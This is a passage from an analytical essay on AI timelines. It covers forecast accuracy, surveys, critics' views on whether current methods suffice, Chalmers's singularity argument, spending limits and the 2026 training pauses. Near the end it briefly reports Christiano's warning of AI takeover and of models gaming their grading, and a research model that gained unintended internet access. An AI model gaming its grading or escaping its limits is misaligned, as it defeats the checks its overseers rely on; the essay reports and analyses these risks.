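The scenario was most clearly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when it reached only 74.5%. AI also seemed to be speeding up research less than the scenario required, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress in time horizons was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but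 only 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. Part of that rise may come from dropping old predictions from the calculation, including predicted benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had turned out too high. They also conceded larger misses that the pace doesn't measure. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey showed no increase in public worry about AI. Todd, who isn't one of the scenario's creators, still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

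The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence about 33 months later, at the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 90%, it would take 37 months and arrive in spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo did their own version of this calculation in February and got mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

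All this assumes that the pace stays the same. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's contribution to the speed of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Progress would then be behind the scenario on average but ahead on the measure its creators care about most, which is also the hardest for others to check.

The forecasters' own medians were later than 2027, so progress at 75% of the predicted speed doesn't show that their expectations were too early. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human coders was 2030, while the model gave December 2028. He thinks 2030 now looks better.

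### "Too slow before, so AGI will come sooner"

The record of past forecasts gives some support for moving experts' AGI dates earlier. Most of the errors underestimated progress, and researchers, superforecasters and the public all made them, about revenue as well as tests. Cotra came third of the 421 respondents in AI Digest's survey, and in March she still thought she had underestimated progress again.

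Past errors don't yet give a reliable way to decide how far to move AGI forecasts, because the corrected date depends heavily on which error is used. LEAP's conditional median for AGI is 24 years away. AI solved a Millennium problem about 17 times sooner than researchers' median forecast, and applying the same correction to LEAP's median would put AGI in 2027. Progress on FrontierMath was about five times as fast as Todd expected, which would put AGI in 2031. On SWE-bench Verified, AI made only 56% of the expected gain, which would put AGI in 2069.

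Surprisingly good benchmark results also don't show whether AI will do well on real jobs or only on benchmarks. Suppose that in 2022 somebody gave a 25% chance that AI would soon do well on both, 25% that it would do well on benchmarks alone, and 50% that it would be slow on both. If the benchmark results since then were 80% likely under either of the first two views and 10% likely under the third, the third view falls to 11% and the other two rise to 44% each. This person is right to expect AGI sooner than before. But another record score would barely help them choose between the two leading views, because both predict it, and only evidence from actual work can separate them.

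Revenue suggests that AI is useful, but output and employment for the whole economy have hardly moved, as most forecasters expected. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with the tasks that agents complete inside companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Forecasts of METR's test results can be correct despite these gaps, but they may be a poor guide to what agents can do on the job.

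The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Researchers build benchmarks that current models fail, and organisers ask about them while scores are low, so scores can exceed forecasts by far more than they can fall short. Errors are less one-sided across broader sets of questions. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes that Open Philanthropy analysed, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and, in its broadest summary, described the researchers' forecasts as "just right".

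The surprises are also correlated. A model that reasons better will score higher in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity at once, so five forecasts that were all too low may reflect a single mistake about the speed of progress since 2024. Forecasters who have corrected that mistake need no further adjustment. Todd says he had corrected it by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

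The case for an earlier date is therefore strongest for forecasts made before the surprises, such as AI Impacts' 2047 date for HLMI and, to a lesser extent, LEAP's AGI dates from the spring. The AI Futures Project's November forecast already reflects this autumn's evidence, and moving it earlier again because past forecasts were too late would count that evidence twice.

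## Whether current methods are enough

Most forecasters who underestimated AI in recent years misjudged how fast existing methods would improve. A forecaster could correct that mistake and still doubt that those methods can reach AGI, let alone superintelligence. We can't infer such doubts from a predicted date alone, because someone who expects AGI in 2035 may be assuming that researchers will come up with a new idea by then.

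### What the AAAI survey asked

The most widely quoted evidence about methods is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) convened 24 experienced researchers and surveyed its wider community, receiving 475 responses. In the survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

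Journalists paraphrased the question in ways that change its meaning. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows it to language models. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes it as a question about adding computing power and data. The survey's phrase covers every approach now in use, but "scaling up" could include new ways of training the same networks or mean only making them bigger, so two respondents who agreed entirely about the technology could have given different answers.

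The 76% probably doesn't come from all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other AI with a physical body). If the share who chose AGI was in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered. Even with 150 answers, the sampling error is only about seven percentage points, so it can't explain the majority among people willing to answer. But those people may have stronger opinions about AGI than those who skipped the topic.

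Academics made up 67% of the sample and corporate researchers 19%, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth from automated research, so a sample with more people from the leading companies might have produced a smaller majority.

The result also doesn't imply a 24% chance that current approaches suffice. Suppose half of the respondents ticked "unlikely" and meant a 30% chance of success, 26% ticked "very unlikely" and meant 5%, and the remaining 24% meant 70%. The average chance of success would be 0.50 × 30% + 0.26 × 5% + 0.24 × 70%, or about 33%.

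AAAI also asked respondents what minimum share of symbolic techniques AI would need for human-level reasoning. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach before neural networks, applies explicit rules to explicit facts, as a chess program or a proof checker does. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half and 38.2% said a quarter or less. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports the members' view as a clear "no" to neural networks alone.

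That answer looks much less plausible now in mathematics, the field where symbolic methods seemed most necessary. Systems built around neural networks have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other open problems. These systems can use proof checkers and other symbolic programs as tools, so symbolic AI may well have contributed, but it was hardly half of the system, though it is unclear what "half" would mean here.

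AAAI prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as companies were starting to train language models to reason at length, so respondents had little chance to see how much this would improve the models. Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him without a comparable effort to understand the systems, an objection that would apply even if scaling worked.

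### How an early date fits with doubts about the method

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary leaves out the answers, so it doesn't show how much of the panel's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 depends on new ideas.

Many experts probably give each view some weight. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

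An expert can, without contradiction, expect AGI fairly soon and doubt that current methods will produce it. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some year, and a 40% chance that current methods will have been enough if it does. The probability of AGI by that year through current methods is then 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%. This researcher could answer in the AAAI survey that scaling current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI, and in another survey that AGI is as likely as not by that year.

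The 40% depends on what counts as current. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but its large-scale use to teach language models to reason was new in 2024. Today it is on everybody's list of current methods. The researcher's answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Meaning of "current methods" | Share of the cases in which AGI arrives | Overall chance by that year |
|---|---|---|
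| The methods of early 2024, on a larger scale | 10% | 5% |
| Today's methods, on a larger scale | 40% | 20% |
| Today's methods, plus ideas discovered by AI that they produced | 60% | 30% |
| Any method | 100% | 50% |

The same researcher can honestly answer 5%, 20% or 30%, depending on what counts as current methods. Published arguments also define them differently. *Position* (2026) argues that systems of agents are a foreseeable route to AGI. It presents them as an alternative to scaling up one "monolithic" model, which it expects to bring diminishing gains. Todd counts agent software among the methods already driving progress. If a team of agents reached AGI next year, Todd could say that current methods had been enough, while someone using the distinction in *Position* could say that scaling one model had not.

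This ambiguity also makes it hard to say who has been right so far. Sceptics who said in 2023 that language models needed a new idea before they could reason well can argue that reinforcement learning was that idea. Defenders of current methods can reply that companies found it within a year or so and applied it to the networks they already had. People could have the same disagreement over a system whose network kept changing as it worked, because such a system might need a new learning method or might only need existing training to run continuously.

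### What the critics think is missing

Several of the best-known critics helped create the methods they now consider insufficient, and they draw on much the same evidence as the defenders. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The critics also disagree with one another about what current systems lack.

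Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks large language models lack an understanding of the physical world. He calls them a dead end, and left Meta to build what he calls world models at a startup, AMI (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A world model predicts how a situation will change if the system takes some action, so the system can compare actions before choosing one.

LeCun accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026) reports on a talk in Seoul in October, in which he attributed this to the predictable sequences in such work and said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

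By the end of November he was arguing that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, and supporting this with a simple calculation, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). In a version he has used in earlier talks, the largest language models train on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second to the brain:

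16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

By this count, a small child has already seen as much data as the model has read.

The number of bytes in visual data doesn't measure how useful the data is. What a person sees barely changes from one moment to the next, and people who are blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else. Companies also train their models on images and on the results of the models' own attempts at tasks, so current methods aren't bound by the limits of learning from text alone.

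LeCun had already conceded mathematics, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute him. But that concession makes his argument less relevant to superintelligence, which requires only cognitive work. If AI can automate AI research without being able to drive, its clumsiness with physical objects may not delay superintelligence much. That clumsiness would matter more if engineering or experimental science depended on the same understanding of the physical world.

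AAAI's chapter on embodied AI goes further than LeCun's calculation. It argues that even watching video can't teach a system how to act, because the system has to try things and see what happens. Yet the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities, and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the main problem is that language models stop learning when their training ends. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the models learn to imitate what people would say, whereas people and animals learn throughout their lives from the consequences of their actions. His criticism is awkward for supporters of scaling, who often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on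 human knowledge.

Developers partly get around the problem by having models keep notes or reread long records of earlier work. That may be enough for a project lasting a week. It is much less certain that this can replace what an employee learns over several years. METR's time horizons can't show whether it can, because METR compares AI with people who are new to the project.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the ARC series of tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He complained that language models had taken up too much of the industry's attention.

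In the latest of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, an agent explores an unfamiliar environment without written instructions and must work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test. With software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human.

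The difference between those scores suggests that most of the failures came from the software around the model. This is strong evidence against the view that systems based on language models can't handle unfamiliar situations. It doesn't refute Sutton's argument, because a model can succeed at the test by remembering its reasoning during the game, without lasting change to its network. The test also has definite goals and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs.

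AGI Society examined these results because Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI. If they are right under some loose definition, current methods have already produced AGI, but whether those methods can produce superintelligence is still largely unsettled.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is most concerned that models generalise far worse than people do. Speaking to Patel in November 2025, he compared them to a student who becomes an excellent competitive programmer after 10,000 hours of practice, and suggested that a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He expected existing approaches to keep improving but to stall before AI could learn as people can. He thought a system that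 could do so was 5 to 20 years away, which could be as early as 2030.

Epoch AI's findings in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) fit his description well. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people.

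These results come from one small organisation grading its own kind of work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The results also measure the gap at only one moment, so they can't show whether it is closing. Still, benchmarks seem to miss something important, since it is otherwise hard to explain why two models with the same benchmark score differ so much on real work.

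Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data and need to be combined with symbolic methods. Todd quotes him dismissing Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy". That dismissal was clearly wrong, because the solution to a previously unsolved problem could not have been in the training data. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and says he was wrong too.

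Critics can still argue that mathematics is unusually easy to check, whereas nobody can automatically verify that a research question is worth asking. The weaknesses Epoch AI found were mostly in this kind of judgement, which models also lacked when METR asked them to design new tests. After the results of 2026, this objection is stronger than the claim that AI can't discover anything new.

### Why the same methods might be enough

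Todd's case for current methods starts from four drivers of AI progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and agent software. In March 2025 he argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he judged that so far they had. He had forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 53% by the end of 2025.

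The argument is stronger for relying on four drivers rather than on bigger networks alone, because if one brings smaller gains for a while, the others can make up for it. But Todd's claim that progress will continue is weaker than a claim that it will reach superintelligence. All four drivers could work until 2028 and still leave AI with the weaknesses that Sutton and Sutskever describe.

Combined benchmarks show no sign of a plateau either. In September, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best. Because the index combines many tests, a lucky result on any one of them affects it less. But those tests have known or checkable answers, so the index is weak evidence about the abilities that critics say are missing.

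Defenders also reply that AI may find the missing ideas itself (the third row of the table above). *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that systems still short of AGI could speed up research into learning from less data. It describes a shortage of data as more likely to slow progress than to stop it, because companies can use extra computation to produce simulations and records of agents at work. If individual systems stopped improving near human level, large groups of them might still achieve far more than any one of them.

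*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), by a researcher at the same company, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. Doubts about the first route are no reason to dismiss the other three, but they don't make those routes likely either. Both works come from a company that is trying to build such systems.

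Self-improvement might also fail to supply the missing ideas. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research agents could be good at improvements that benchmarks capture but much worse at breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments or develop "taste". Automated research would then speed up only narrow progress. More hopefully, the paper also says AI could help design better training environments, which would matter because much of what looks like progress in algorithms may really be progress in data.

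Researchers who study this question share some of the pessimism. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its authors predicted how well an agent would do. Only five gave it a 40% chance or better of writing a paper that would satisfy the original researchers. Seven expected that if it failed, the cause would be a lack of creativity and judgement, while one expected poor execution. These were guesses by a dozen people about the agents of June 2026, but Epoch AI later observed the same weakness that most of them expected.

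The missing idea may not require much originality, however. Companies made language models much better at reasoning by applying an old technique on a large scale and running many experiments. If the same approach can solve learning on the job, AI agents that work persistently but have few original ideas could contribute a great deal. If it needs a concept nobody has thought of, the evidence so far gives less reason to expect AI to come up with one soon.

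Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, seems to expect current AI development to produce dangerous capabilities very quickly. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* reported in November 2026 that he told a Toronto audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

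Critics point to the same dependence on scores as a reason to think AI will fall short. Both could be right, because a system trained this way might be excellent at hacking and planning but poor at judging which research matters. Christiano's warning is not quite a forecast of superintelligence, because he didn't give a probability and AI could perhaps take over without being much better than the best humans at virtually everything. But three years leaves little time for people to invent and scale up an entirely different method, so he presumably has in mind systems much like today's, with whatever improvements AI makes to them along the way.

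## The argument that progress would have to stop entirely

Critics of current methods mostly expect AI to keep improving, with those methods or with new ones. Some people argue that superintelligence therefore shouldn't be dismissed. If AI keeps improving and nothing holds it at human level, they reason, it should eventually go far beyond that level. Anyone who gives superintelligence a probability near zero must then expect progress to stop entirely, which they find implausible.

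### Chalmers's version and later ones

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out step by step. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
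2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it lies somewhere between AI+ and AI++, so it doesn't require the whole of the third step.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He expects AI+ to follow because people can usually improve a method once it works. This isn't true of every method. Parents can't produce geniuses by getting better at reproduction, and a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning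 looks easier to extend, since researchers can improve the algorithm and continue the training. For the last step, Chalmers relies on I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

A "defeater" is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build more intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers doesn't define a defeater as anything that could prevent superintelligence, because he would then be concluding that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which is close to trivial.

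Nick Bostrom's 2014 "technological completion conjecture", quoted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), comes closest to the claim that progress would have to stop entirely. According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify a date.

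Williams (2026), who sympathises with the sceptics, gives a more recent version of the argument in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He knows of no knockdown argument against imminent superintelligence, and concludes that sceptics must allow that people who expect it soon might be right. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will progress, not the direction of progress.

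Put together and brought up to date, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI improves as companies put in more computation, data and research.
2. Those inputs are still growing.
3. Nobody knows of a ceiling at human ability.
4. Many separate companies and countries want the result, so the work would continue if one of them gave up.
5. AI will therefore become much better than the best humans unless something blocks it, and a probability near zero requires confidence in a blocker.

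Sarma and colleagues partly support the claims about inputs. They find real predictive value in computing trends, which follow from the economics of hardware; in investment, because investors have their own money at stake; and in scaling laws, which have held up well so far. Chalmers would find it surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence just recently. *On Inevitability* (2026) rejects the idea that superintelligence is bound to come, but grants that machines can probably outdo brains, because evolution can't plan ahead or easily undo earlier changes. These are good reasons to doubt that human ability is the limit for all machines, but a particular method could still level off around there, as several critics of language models expect.

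### How likely the blockers would have to be

Suppose that three things could block superintelligence before the end of 2036, and that they are independent of each other. The probabilities are invented.

| Blocker | Chance that it occurs | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 40% | 60% |
| Inputs run short | 25% | 75% |
| Deliberate halt | 10% | 90% |
| **None of the three** | | 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ **40%** |

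Anyone who puts the last figure as low as 5% would have to think each of the three blockers is about 63% likely, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. If they left the other two chances the same, they would have to think the technical plateau is 93% likely.

The argument requires skeptics to be confident that something will stop progress, which is easier to justify than confidence that any particular obstacle will. If AI faces ten independent obstacles, each with a 25% chance of stopping it, the chance that it gets past them all is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. But a long list of obstacles can make success look less likely than it is. The same risk may appear under several names, and if AI gets past the early obstacles, the later ones are probably easier to get past as well.

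The blockers are unlikely to be independent. If the three in the table never occurred together, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 25%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 60%. Some overlap seems likely because a technical plateau would scare off investors. But a deliberate halt is more likely if AI keeps improving fast enough to frighten people. For example, inputs might have a 40% chance of running short with a plateau and 15% without one, while a halt might have a 2.5% chance with a plateau and 15% without one. The overall chances of a shortage and a halt would still be 25% and 10%, and the chance of avoiding all three blockers would be 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 43%. This is close to the result for independent blockers because the two kinds of dependence nearly cancel out.

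A much bigger problem is that superintelligence may fail to arrive by 2036 even if nothing blocks it. Someone who accepts the 40% chance that nothing blocks progress, and thinks unobstructed progress has a 30% chance of getting there in time, would get 12% (40% × 30%). With an 80% chance instead of 30%, the result would be 32%. A forecaster could add "progress is too slow" to the list of blockers, but that would make the argument nearly trivial, as Chalmers warned.

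The argument is aimed at sceptics such as the computer scientist Cal Newport. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, they are many key innovations away. His position doesn't require progress to stop. For example, if superintelligence required ten innovations and researchers found one every three years, it would take until the mid-2050s. The weak point in his position is that he would need evidence for the number of innovations required.

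Progress could even continue forever without reaching superintelligence. Chalmers imagines a series of machines in which the first gain in intelligence is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but the gains compound to a total improvement of only about 21%. He thinks this pattern is unlikely, but earlier estimates of the returns to AI research leave the question open.

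Chalmers accepted his argument in full without expecting human-level AI soon. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Events since then may well have changed his mind about the date.

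### Chips, power, data and money

The inputs to AI have been growing at rates that can't last. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, examined how long this growth could continue. The computation used for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI concluded that this trend could probably continue until 2030. Companies could then carry out a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4.

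The figure of 2 × 10²⁹ came from electric power, the tightest limit. The supply of chips would allow a run several times larger. On Epoch AI's central estimate, data would allow an even larger run, but that estimate was very uncertain because it depended on how much models can learn from images, video and text written by other models. The time it takes to pass information between huge numbers of chips would limit only runs larger still. The study estimated what would be physically feasible and left open whether companies would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars that a run on that scale would require.

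Companies are now spending on that scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). In a sign of strain, the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

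This growth must slow. Spending by the four companies is rising about 1.8-fold this year. If it continued at that rate, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. Only an enormous increase in AI revenue could pay for that.

In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Todd argues that better AI has required exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers. He expects bottlenecks around 2030. Simplifying a little, he says either AI will reach AGI by about then or progress will slow significantly.

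Progress could slow significantly without stopping. If spending levels off in 2030 but chip improvements let each dollar buy 40% more computation every year, the computation used in training runs would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of fourfold. Another 10,000-fold increase would take 27 years instead of less than seven. Researchers would also continue to find better algorithms, though with fewer new chips for their experiments.

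The effect on a forecast can be large. The table uses invented numbers to compare a constant 8% yearly chance of superintelligence from 2027 with one that drops to 2% after 2030.

| Superintelligence by the end of | Yearly chance stays at 8% | Yearly chance drops to 2% after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 28% | 28% |
| 2036 | 57% | 37% |
| 2050 | 86% | 52% |

In the right-hand column, progress never stops, but the median still moves from 2035 to 2048. The next four years are then the most likely ones for superintelligence to arrive, and if it doesn't arrive in that time, a forecaster should expect a long wait.

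The slowdown could come later than Todd suggests. If AI now does a growing share of AI research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, companies need fewer additional human researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of over $100 billion a year also makes it easier to finance more chips. But that revenue is much smaller than the $740 billion of annual investment, so the slowdown could come sooner if investors lose confidence.

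### AI winters and supersonic airliners

AI has had long slumps before, known as AI winters. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut its support for the field. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and funding fell again. Chalmers writes that the pioneers of a method have repeatedly made optimistic predictions that ended in disappointment. He notes that many of those predictions weren't obviously unreasonable at the time, so their failure should make people more cautious.

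Research continued through both AI winters, and some of the work on neural networks that led to today's systems was done during the second. This history counts against the idea that a slump would end AI for good, but it also shows that a slump can last long enough to matter for a ten-year forecast. One that began in 2029 and lasted eight years would take up the rest of that period.

Another AI winter would probably be milder than the earlier ones, which hit a field that depended on government grants and had few paying customers. AI companies would still have products to sell after a crash, but they might have trouble financing the next generation of data centres, which current methods need to keep improving at the recent rate.

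Passenger aircraft are a better example of a plateau that lasted. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 at about twice the speed of sound. British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003, and airline passengers have flown slower than sound ever since. Faster travel was physically possible and some customers wanted it, but Concorde burned too much fuel, and governments restricted its routes because of the noise.

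Extending the trend in airliner speeds from 1930 to 1976 would have given a badly wrong forecast for 2026. AI could stall in the same way if each improvement cost more than customers would pay for it. So far there is little sign of that, because revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. The supersonic airliner Concorde is also a weak precedent for sceptics, because engineers did build it, and a superintelligence too expensive for most uses would still count as superintelligence.

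### How many would have to give up

In the invented figures above, a deliberate halt is the least likely of the three blockers. Chalmers would probably have ranked them differently, since he thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the technology. He also saw that prevention might be hard. Cadets and staff at West Point agreed, when he discussed it with them, that the American government wouldn't try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

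One premise of the argument is that many separate actors want superintelligence, so they are unlikely to all give up. If five companies are racing and each has an independent 50% chance of giving up, the chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. In an essay quoted by Grace, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more strongly that chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after one organisation could build a dangerous system, five others could too. He argued that the leaders would only gain time by holding back, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

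*On Inevitability* disputes that there are so many actors, asking "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" It counts only two countries in the race, the United States and China, and two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. It adds that a small group of researchers moves between these companies and that each advance costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

This is a good objection, at least for the next few years. One American law could bind every American company, so the five decisions in the calculation might really be one. An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly everybody who can build the most advanced systems. Yudkowsky's point becomes more important over time, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls, so a ban would have to cover more people each year. That makes a halt until 2036 much easier to imagine than a permanent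 one.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace argues that the world does not build every technology it can. She lists valuable technologies that caution or ethics have slowed, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists working on recombinant DNA agreed to a moratorium on their own research, and lasting restrictions on some experiments followed. Chinese authorities imprisoned a researcher who had edited the genes of babies.

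She also notes that countries with different cultures often adopted similar restrictions without negotiating them. Economic incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though hundreds of thousands of Americans a year were dying of bacterial infections.

These cases are persuasive evidence that a profitable technology can be held back for decades, but they are less useful for judging whether people will hold back AI. Few companies had built a business on human cloning when governments banned it, whereas AI already earns a great deal and much of the stock market depends on it. Many of the cases also involve technologies that were built but adopted slowly, such as nuclear power, which spread less than it could have.

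Whether a country or company should race depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Grace illustrates this with a simple game. Two players have ten units each, and building AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, but if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that both lose everything. The payoffs, compared with a world in which nobody builds, are:

| | The other player builds | The other player abstains |
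|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

In Grace's example where *p* is 50%, building yields −6 if the other player builds and −1 if they abstain. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and an agreement to abstain could hold. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever *p* is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the other player does, which makes the situation a genuine arms race; above 90%, abstaining is.

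A player who put the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, the median among AI Impacts respondents, would race in this game. Grace stresses that the game's numbers are made up, and a player who valued survival at far more than ten units would stop racing at a much lower risk. She later repeated in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) that going fast isn't clearly good even from a selfish point of view. The game supports her claim that a race isn't inevitable, but it also shows that players who think the danger is small will race unless somebody stops them.

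Talk of inevitability could affect the decisions of people who develop and fund AI. Grace argued in Time in 2023 that describing AI as an arms race "strengthens the narrative" that researchers and investors need to pursue their own interests. *On Inevitability* describes company executives who believe that superintelligence is coming soon whatever they do, and so conclude that they had better build it first. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, told the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate human decisions.

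A forecast could plausibly help bring about what it predicts in this way, and Sarma and colleagues list such feedback among the limitations of forecasting. A forecast can also work against what it predicts. The AI Futures Project, for example, publishes some of the earliest dates and uses them to argue for a slowdown. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies briefly paused or delayed training in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purpose was to gain time to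 secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

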